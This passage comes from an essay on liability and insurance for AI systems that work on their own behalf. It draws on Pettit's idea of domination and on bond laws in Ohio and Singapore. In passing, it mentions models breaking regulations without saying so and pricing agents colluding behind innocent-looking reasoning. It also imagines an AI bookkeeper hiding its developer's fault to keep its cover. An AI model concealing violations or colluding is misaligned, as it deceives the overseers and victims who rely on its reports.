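Advocates of AI personhood can reply that companies cannot suffer either, yet the law holds them responsible. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), which Arbel and colleagues cite, the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for paying illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The trial court had fined the company $108,000 and also convicted the manager involved. A company can send a lawyer to court, hand over its records, admit fault and change its procedures, and the law could require the same of an AI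 system.

The reply only partly works. The railroad case also had a human manager to convict, whereas a free AI system might have no human to hold responsible. An AI system's explanations can also be unreliable. In 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the model at least mentioned the regulation it was breaking, which would help an investigator. The other 4% had no such mention, and some of the most obedient models had the highest share of these silent violations. The pricing agents in *Collusion Risks* show that written reasoning can look innocent even when the behaviour isn't.

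In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to organisations, which can be fit to bear responsibility if they face significant choices, can judge them and have control over what they do. He suggests that an AI system that does not meet these conditions might still do high-stakes work under a liability-transfer arrangement, in which a person or organisation takes on responsibility for it in advance.

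An ordinary surety or insurer takes on only the debt. To satisfy List's condition in more than a financial sense, the law would have to give somebody further duties, such as keeping the logs, appearing in court and explaining the error. Brensing would place each AI-run company under a human-controlled holding company that is ultimately liable, so there would be people to question. But a holding company normally has limited liability too, so victims would still need security if it had little money.

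For the bookkeeping error, firm A and the bank would probably get most of what they could get from a human bookkeeper if an insurance policy paid after a proper finding and a named person had to produce the records. These arrangements would do much less for the family of someone an AI system had killed.

### Whether loss of cover stops the system

An AI system that needs financial cover to work, such as a bond or insurance, has to stop when it loses that cover, much as a freight broker loses its registration if it cannot restore its bond. This suspends the system only if other people enforce the rule, either because the firm that would use the system refuses to or because whoever rents it computing power cuts it off.

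*BE-CTDE* (2026) describes a scheme for groups of AI agents that learn together. Each agent stakes tokens and forfeits them when the software flags its behaviour as anomalous. If its balance falls below a minimum, the scheme freezes the balance and ignores what the agent contributes to the group's training. But this "does not itself remove a physical agent", so an excluded robot could still be moving around a warehouse.

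Automatic exclusion can also exclude honest agents. In this scheme, an agent that is not flagged gets its stake back with a reward. If the software wrongly flagged an honest agent 7.4% of the time, the false-alarm rate that Hua and colleagues measured for their own rules, the agent would need a reward of about 8% of its stake in every round to break even on average, leaving aside any share of other agents' forfeits. With a smaller reward, it would lose money on average and eventually drop out.

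Timing is a bigger problem in the bookkeeping case. Fourteen months pass between the system's move to firm B and the discovery of the misdated payments, and its insurance would stay in force that whole time because nobody would have made a claim. After the discovery, a court order or a warning from the developer could stop the system faster than an insurer that waits until the policy is due for renewal.

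Losing insurance works better as a sanction against a single system with a bad record than against a defect in a widely used model. Cancelling one policy would not stop other copies with the same fault, which may have other insurers. If every insurer dropped the model at once, 1,000 clients could lose their AI bookkeepers on the same day, including those whose accounts were in order. A regulator might prefer to let the copies keep working under supervision while the developer fixed the fault.

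### Who else should stay liable

In his interview with Filan, Salib argued against making the developer pay for everything a free AI system does. Lawyers and economists often want to place liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If the law let a system work on its own behalf, the developer would have few ways to change the system's behaviour, and some of those would be illegal. Salib would therefore place much of the liability on the system itself.

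Salib would still hold the developer liable if it had trained the system negligently, because otherwise the developer would have less reason to give the system good values before releasing it. Filan asked whether a mother could be sued for doing something in pregnancy that made her child more likely to become a criminal. Salib thought she probably couldn't, and preferred the comparison with a company and its contractor, where the law can hold either or both liable.

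One can argue against this that developers should pay for harm wherever their systems work. A fault that begins in training affects every copy, and the developer can correct it once for all of them. The developer is also easier to find than a system that has moved, and usually has more money. However, this rule could severely limit the systems' freedom. If 1,000 independent AI bookkeepers each caused $10,000 of expected harm a year, their developer would owe an average of $10 million a year for systems that no longer earned it anything, which would give it a strong reason not to let them go.

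The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes some way towards making developers liable. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defect do not have to prove that the developer was negligent. A developer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, unless it was due to software or updates still within the developer's control. A developer that could no longer update the bookkeeping system might escape liability for a habit the system picked up at firm A, but not for a fault it already had at release.

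The directive would not help in the bookkeeping case, though, because Firm A and the bank are both companies that have lost money. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses. It is much more relevant to a household robot that injures somebody.

The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bank seems to be a third party, but Firm A, which hired the system, may not be.

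The principal could also become less liable. A firm is usually liable for harm its employees do in the course of their work, but usually not for harm done by an independent contractor. A system that chooses its own clients resembles a contractor. The bank could therefore lose its claim against firm A merely because the bookkeeper had become free, even if firm A had given the instruction that caused the error. A legislature could prevent this by keeping principals liable for their own instructions and for failing to supervise.

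Dividing liability does little for victims if one party cannot pay its share. Suppose a court finds the developer 30% responsible for the $1,000,000 loss and the system 70%. If each owes only its own share, the developer pays $300,000, the system pays its $100,000, and the victims lose the other $600,000. If the victims may collect the whole sum from either, the developer pays $900,000, and Salib's objection to burdening a developer that has lost control applies almost in full. With a $1,000,000 policy on the system, the insurer pays the system's $700,000 share, the developer pays only for its own negligence, and firm A and the bank recover everything.

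## Who posts the security and what power that gives them

A $1,000,000 policy would protect firm A and the bank well, but only if someone agrees to sell one to the bookkeeping system. If the law lets an AI system choose its principal only while it has cover, whoever provides the cover in effect decides whether the system can choose.

### Insurance from the developer

In his 2025 interview with Salib, Filan suggested that the law could require an AI system with legal rights to buy liability insurance from its developer. Drivers must carry insurance because they can do more damage than they can pay for. A new AI system has the same problem, but its developer usually has plenty of money. The policy might include a deductible so that the system still bore part of each loss. Because the developer would have to pay for accidents, it would have a reason to build safe systems.

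Salib replied that a sole seller could charge a monopoly price, and that a system whose freedom depended on the policy would be willing to pay an astronomical amount. Letting the system buy from anyone would lower the price, but the developer would then bear fewer of the losses and have less reason to make the system safe before releasing it. Filan agreed that this looked like a bad problem for his proposal.

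To illustrate Salib's worry about price, suppose the bookkeeping system can earn $100,000 a year above its running costs if it is free, and keeps nothing if it stays with its owner. The system would then pay almost $100,000 for a policy that an ordinary insurer would sell for $14,300. A developer that charged $99,000 would collect nearly everything the system earned, much as an owner does now. The developer could also refuse to insure work for a rival.

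A regulator could cap the price but would have trouble choosing the cap. If the annual chance of a serious error could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, the right premium could be anywhere from $2,900 to $71,400. The developer knows more about the true rate than the regulator does. It would hesitate to claim the rate is 5%, though, because its other customers would hear that its model often makes serious errors.

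A sole seller is less dangerous if it cannot set its own terms. Oregon requires lawyers in private practice to buy their basic malpractice coverage from a single fund run by the state bar. The fund charges every lawyer the same basic amount regardless of their claims record, so it cannot use the price to control anyone, but it also gives lawyers no discount for being careful.

Salib's worry about safety is justified for free systems. Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers each carry a 1% annual risk, and the developer could cut it to 0.5%, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year. If the developer insures them all at a fixed price, it saves the $5 million. If outside insurers cover them, each premium falls by about $7,100, but the systems keep that saving. If the developer still owned the systems, it could charge users more for a model that was cheaper to insure.

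The two problems can be separated, because the developer's incentive doesn't have to come from selling the policy. Windfall Trust suggests that developers might receive a share of their systems' earnings, so that they still have a reason to create them. A legislature could combine this with a duty to pay part of every loss. Suppose the developer receives 20% of what each bookkeeper earns after its premium and pays 30% of any harm, while outside insurers cover the other 70% for a premium of $10,000 for each system. The developer then collects $18 million a year from 1,000 systems and pays out $3 million on average. Halving the risk would save it $1.5 million in claims and raise its share of earnings by $1 million, because premiums would fall. It would therefore make a safety improvement that halved the risk and cost $2 million a year. With the earnings share alone, it would gain only about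 $1.4 million and would not make the improvement.

Salib's objection to charging a developer for systems it no longer controls would still apply to the $3 million, but less strongly for faults the developer could have fixed before release. The arrangement also needs real competition among outside insurers, who must be able to test the model. A developer that refused them access could effectively become the only seller of insurance, so the law would have to require it to give all insurers access on equal terms.

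### What a backer can make a system do

A backer needs some power over the system for ordinary business reasons, but it can use the same power for other purposes.

| Power | Ordinary use | Possible misuse against the bookkeeping system |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse cover | Turning away a system that fails its tests | Refusing to cover work for a competitor of the backer |
| Change the price | Charging more after the model changes | Raising the premium to take most of the system's pay |
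| Cancel | Ending cover after repeated errors | Threatening to cancel if the system reports the backer's own mistakes |
| Set rules of conduct | Requiring a second check of large entries | Making the system buy all its computing power from the backer |
| Demand repayment | Recovering a claim from the system's savings | Taking everything the system earns for years |

Few backers hold all these powers. Usually only a surety can demand repayment. A neutral escrow agent has almost no power, but someone who lent the AI system the money to put in escrow could have a lot.

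How a backer uses its power also depends on its other interests. An insurance company mostly wants premiums and few claims, and does not much care whether the system works for firm A or firm B. Firm A and the developer do care, so if either were the backer, it could threaten to cancel the security to keep the system where it is.

This dependence can also harm victims. Suppose the developer provides the cover, and the system discovers that a fault in its model caused the error in firm A's books. Firm A could use that information to sue the developer. If the developer can end the system's cover the next day, the system has a strong reason to say nothing. The security would then have made the system answer to the developer and left firm A worse off.

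### Depending on someone's will or on a rule

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, without having to respect the other's interests. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is unfree because everything depends on the master's continuing good will.

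Suppose two bookkeeping systems each pay a different insurer $14,300 a year, and neither insurer ever cancels a policy. Insurer X may cancel at any time without giving a reason. Insurer Y may cancel only on grounds listed in the policy, with 90 days' notice, and an independent panel decides disputes. The systems do the same work for the same money, but on Pettit's account only X dominates its customer. X's customer has a reason to please X in matters unrelated to risk, for example by avoiding clients who are suing X.

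Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that such power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. On their view, if X would never cancel without good reason, its customer has lost little freedom. The disagreement matters less here because a system that plans ahead cannot be sure how X will behave and may change its own behavior just in case.

Publishing the rules does not by itself remove domination, because a published policy may let the insurer cancel for any reason. Pettit also holds that a state can dominate people through its laws if those people have no share in controlling the laws and no effective way to contest them. AI systems cannot vote, so their protection would have to come mainly from courts and appeals.

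Pettit was writing about people, and domination may not wrong an AI system that has no interests of its own. But Salib and Goldstein's argument from human safety gives a separate reason to care about domination, because a system that expected its backer to take whatever it gained would have little reason to keep trading with humans.

### Ohio's bond for Black settlers

Governments have made people's freedom depend on security before. An Ohio act of January 1807 required Black people who settled in the state to provide a $500 bond within twenty days. At least two landowners had to sign it, promising to pay if the settler misbehaved or became unable to support themselves, and a court clerk had to approve the signers. If a settler produced no bond, the overseers of the poor had to remove them from the township. Anyone who employed or sheltered a settler who had no bond risked a fine of up to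 $100, half of which went to the informer.

The Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal charity, says that $500 in 1807 would be over $13,000 today. It also says that the fine was $150 and that the landowners had to be white, but the act sets a maximum fine of $100 and does not mention the landowners' race.

The same act barred Black people from testifying in any case in which either party was white. If a white landowner demanded unpaid work in return for signing, the settler could not testify against him. No one knows how often this happened.

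Officials seldom enforced the bond. Quillin's *The Color Line in Ohio* (1913), which shares many prejudices of its time, calls the bond requirement probably the least strictly enforced of the state's "Black Laws". Ohio's Black population grew from 337 in 1800 to 9,586 in 1830. Some settlers did find sureties, including many in a group of seventy freed people who reached Lawrence County in 1827. According to Milestone Documents' *Ohio Black Code*, the historian Paul Finkelman stresses the weak enforcement, while Stephen Middleton shows how Black Ohioans challenged the laws and even used them to protect their freedom.

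But officials could revive the rule whenever they liked. In 1829, after the state's supreme court had upheld it, Cincinnati gave its Black residents sixty days to find sureties or leave, and few found them. When the deadline passed, white mobs attacked Black residents for three days. By Quillin's account, they killed or wounded many people, and between one and two thousand Black residents left for Canada. In January 1830 the authorities in Portsmouth, on the Ohio River, drove out all eighty of the town's Black residents.

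A bond did not guarantee acceptance either. The Virginia politician John Randolph freed several hundred people in his will and arranged for them to have land in Ohio. In 1846 white residents stopped the freed people from settling on it, even though they had posted their bonds, according to *Black Laws of 1804 and 1807*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Ohio's legislature repealed the bond requirement in 1849.

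In Pettit's terms, the settlers depended on landowners who might refuse to sign and on officials who might start enforcing the law. The act was public, but the settlers had no control over it because Ohio's constitution gave only white men the vote. Twenty-two years of lax enforcement did not make them secure. Regulators who rarely enforced a security rule for AI systems could likewise suddenly apply it to systems that had become unpopular.

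The comparison covers only the legal device. Ohio's legislators wanted to keep Black people out, and the settlers' conduct gave no good reason for a bond. An AI bookkeeper, by contrast, could do $1,000,000 of harm. The settlers were also people with a full moral claim to live and work where they chose, and nobody has established such a claim for AI systems.

### Singapore's bond for domestic workers

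In Singapore, employers of migrant domestic workers must buy a S$5,000 security bond from a bank or insurer for each worker who is not Malaysian, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Security bond requirements for MDWs*. The employer may not charge the worker for the bond. If it is not in force when she arrives, immigration officers refuse her entry.

The employer can lose the S$5,000 bond for paying the worker late or breaking the permit's conditions, or if the worker breaks them, goes missing, or stays after her permit ends. An employer who told her the conditions and promptly reported any violation is not liable for what she did. When she moves to another household, the old employer is released from the bond and the new one must buy a fresh one, according to the Ministry of Manpower.

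Critics have long argued that the bond encourages employers to confine workers. In *Singapore domestic workers suffer grave abuses* (2005), Human Rights Watch called it an incentive for employers to restrict workers' movements so that they could not run away. The organization interviewed 29 workers whose employers had forbidden them to leave the home alone. A later study, which drew on more than 800 workers over 18 months, found that the bond increased employers' fears and often led to "draconian" controls, such as taking passports and refusing rest days, according to The Jakarta Post's *Singapore urged to fix rules on hiring domestic workers to stop forced labor* (2019). The ministry said the study did not accurately reflect conditions (Kok, *Singapore's foreign domestic workers vulnerable to forced labour, report finds*).

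Some of these practices are common among migrant workers generally. In a question included in the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Issue of Work permit holders not keeping their passport* (2026), an MP cited a 2024 ministry survey in which over 31% of work permit holders across all industries did not keep their own passports. The ministry says it takes a serious view of employers who keep passports.

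The employers' fear looks out of proportion to the risk. According to The Straits Times (2011), fewer than 250 foreign workers a year went missing between 2008 and 2010, and some of their employers kept their deposits. Singapore had about 870,000 work permit holders in 2011. At that rate, an employer who stands to lose S$5,000 if a worker disappears would lose less than S$1.50 a year on average. Domestic workers may disappear at a different rate from other workers, and confinement may be one reason so few disappeared.

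Employers can also insure against the loss. An insurer that pays on the bond can normally recover the money from the employer, but it will waive that right for about S$53.50, according to ValueChampion's *Explaining the Required Bond Deposits For Hiring a Domestic Worker*. An employer who still confines a worker when a small fee would remove most of the financial risk either does not understand the bond or has other reasons.

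Employers also have sources of power besides the bond. *Soft violence*, a study based on interviews with 30 employers, explains that a domestic worker needs her employer's permission to transfer to another job. HOME, a Singapore charity for migrant workers, says that an employer can cancel her permit online without her knowledge and send her home immediately. Singapore's main employment law does not cover the country's roughly 286,300 migrant domestic workers, according to *Self-compassion in context*. So nobody can say how much of the confinement the bond causes. A comparison with Malaysian workers, whose employers need no bond, might help, although Malaysian workers also differ in other ways.

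Debt adds to the pressure. Human Rights Watch found that many workers spent their first four to ten months with little or no pay, working off recruitment charges. A bookkeeping system that owed a surety $900,000 could be in a similar position for years. Capping the share of its earnings that the surety could take would help, but it would raise the price of bonds.

The clearest lesson for AI is that security should pay out when a system causes harm, never because it leaves. An employer in Singapore can lose money because the worker leaves, even if she harms nobody. If firm A forfeited a deposit whenever its AI bookkeeper went to firm B without permission, it would have a similar reason to withhold the system's stored memory or login credentials, much as some employers keep workers' passports.

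The analogy is weaker on confinement, because keeping an AI system off outside networks can be a reasonable safety precaution, while locking a woman in a flat is an abuse. Singapore's bond also exists mainly to enforce immigration rules, so it doesn't show whether security posted to compensate victims would lead to similar control.

A bond can also protect the worker. The Philippine government used to require a S$7,000 bond from employers of Filipino domestic workers in Singapore. According to the insurer MSIG, the bond was meant to ensure that employers paid wages on time and provided medical cover. The Manila Bulletin's *S$7,000 bond no longer required for SG employers hiring OFWs* (2022) reports that the two governments agreed to end it. Firm A could post a similar bond to guarantee that it would pay its AI bookkeeper and hand over the records the bookkeeper needed to leave.

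### Making the system less dependent

The most obvious remedy is several backers, so that if one insurer refuses the system for a bad reason, another can take the business. This works only if they judge independently. If they all rely on one certification standard or one claims database, a single mistake could lead them all to refuse the system. Changing insurers under claims-made cover could also cost $28,600 for the tail. And there may be few insurers to choose from, since many ordinary ones are preparing to exclude AI.

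AI systems could instead insure one another. Shipowners have long done this through mutual clubs, which collect extra money from members after a bad year. If 1,000 bookkeepers each contributed their $100,000, the fund would have $100 million, enough for several years of independent errors. But if the bookkeepers were copies of one model and all failed together, they would owe $1 billion and victims would get ten cents on the dollar, so the fund would need members built on different models.

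Members of a mutual fund can also dominate outsiders. A new AI system that could do the members' work more cheaply would threaten their income, so they would have a reason to refuse to admit it. The voting rules would also need care, because a system that could copy itself might gain a thousand votes. People who worry about AI systems acting together against humans may not want them to build up a large common fund.

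A government could be the backer of last resort, as the US government is for some job applicants through its Federal Bonding Program. American states also make car insurers share the drivers whom nobody wants to cover. Such a scheme might charge AI bookkeepers with unknown error rates $29,500 each. Systems that could show a lower risk would buy cheaper policies elsewhere, leaving the scheme with the riskiest ones. If those had a 5% error rate, the scheme would lose more than $20,000 a year on each. Taxpayers or other insurers would have to cover the loss, and a legislature that disliked AI independence could stop funding the scheme. A public backer passes Pettit's test only if its decisions follow rules that a court can enforce.

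Lawmakers could also restrict private backers. They could require an insurer to explain any refusal, cite only reasons related to risk, and keep a policy in force for three years at an agreed price. Fixing the price and term would raise the premium. If there is a 10% chance that retraining has raised the system's annual risk from 1% to 5%, an insurer that cannot reprice or cancel would expect to pay $14,000 a year in claims instead of $10,000. The system's annual premium would then rise by $5,700, from $14,300 to $20,000.

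Requiring insurers to give reasons helps less when nobody knows the true risk, because they can defend almost any price. A published formula that treats all copies of a model alike would be harder to abuse. Guaranteed cover weakens a safeguard that security is supposed to provide, because the backer can no longer stop a dangerous system by cancelling. A court or regulator would need the power to suspend the system after hearing the system's side.

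### Saving enough to need no backer

A system that owned $1,000,000 and kept it in reserve would not need anyone else's promise. Suppose the bookkeeping system does better than in the earlier examples and saves $150,000 a year after paying its premiums. It starts with $100,000, so saving the other $900,000 would take six years, or nine if it saved $100,000 a year.

The system would still need insurance in the meantime, but less each year. After three years it would have $550,000, and a policy for the remaining $450,000 would cost about $6,400. If it then caused a $1,000,000 loss, all its savings would go to the victims, and it would need nearly seven more years to reach the target.

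The chance of such a loss during the six years is about 6%. Replacement is a much bigger obstacle. If new models displace half of all systems each year, one in 64 will still be working after six years. A system that lasted two years would have saved $400,000.

Covering itself with its own $1,000,000 reserve costs an AI system about $60,000 a year in lost earnings and average claims, compared with $14,300 for insurance. The reserve would be most useful as a threat in bargaining, because no backer could charge much more than $60,000 a year to a system that could cover itself. A partial reserve gives much less bargaining power. A system with $400,000 still cannot work until somebody provides the other $600,000, and a sole seller could charge nearly as much for that as for the full $1,000,000.

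### The comparison with human professionals

Doctors and building contractors also depend on insurers or sureties, and few people would call them unfree. If they can accept this dependence, AI systems might be able to as well.

The comparison is fair where the conditions are similar. A doctor can usually approach several insurers, complain to a regulator about unfair treatment, and sue. Even so, some doctors say the cost of tail cover keeps them in a job they would rather leave.

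The greatest difference between insuring a surgeon and insuring an AI system is what happens when cover ends. A surgeon who can't get insurance can still teach or write, and she keeps her house and her vote. If the law requires AI systems to have cover before they can choose whom they work for, a bookkeeping system that loses its policy goes back to its owner, who may retrain or delete it. This makes its insurer's power closer to that of Pettit's kind master than to that of a surgeon's insurer.

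Lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring cover only for dangerous work. The system would then need a policy to keep firm A's books, but not to be free. With $100,000 of its own, it could take jobs such as tutoring or translating letters, as long as the total harm it could do in them was under $100,000. It could pay for any harm in full, so it would not be judgment-proof and would need no backer. Regulators would have to estimate the worst case for each kind of work and stop the system from taking too many small jobs at once.

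This fallback lasts only while the system can pay for its computing power. If it costs $5,000 a month to run and cannot find safe work, it will spend its $100,000 in twenty months, leaving less each month to pay for any harm it does. A rule could require hosts to store a system that can no longer pay instead of deleting it. Storage would cost far less than running the system and would let it return to work if it later found a backer.
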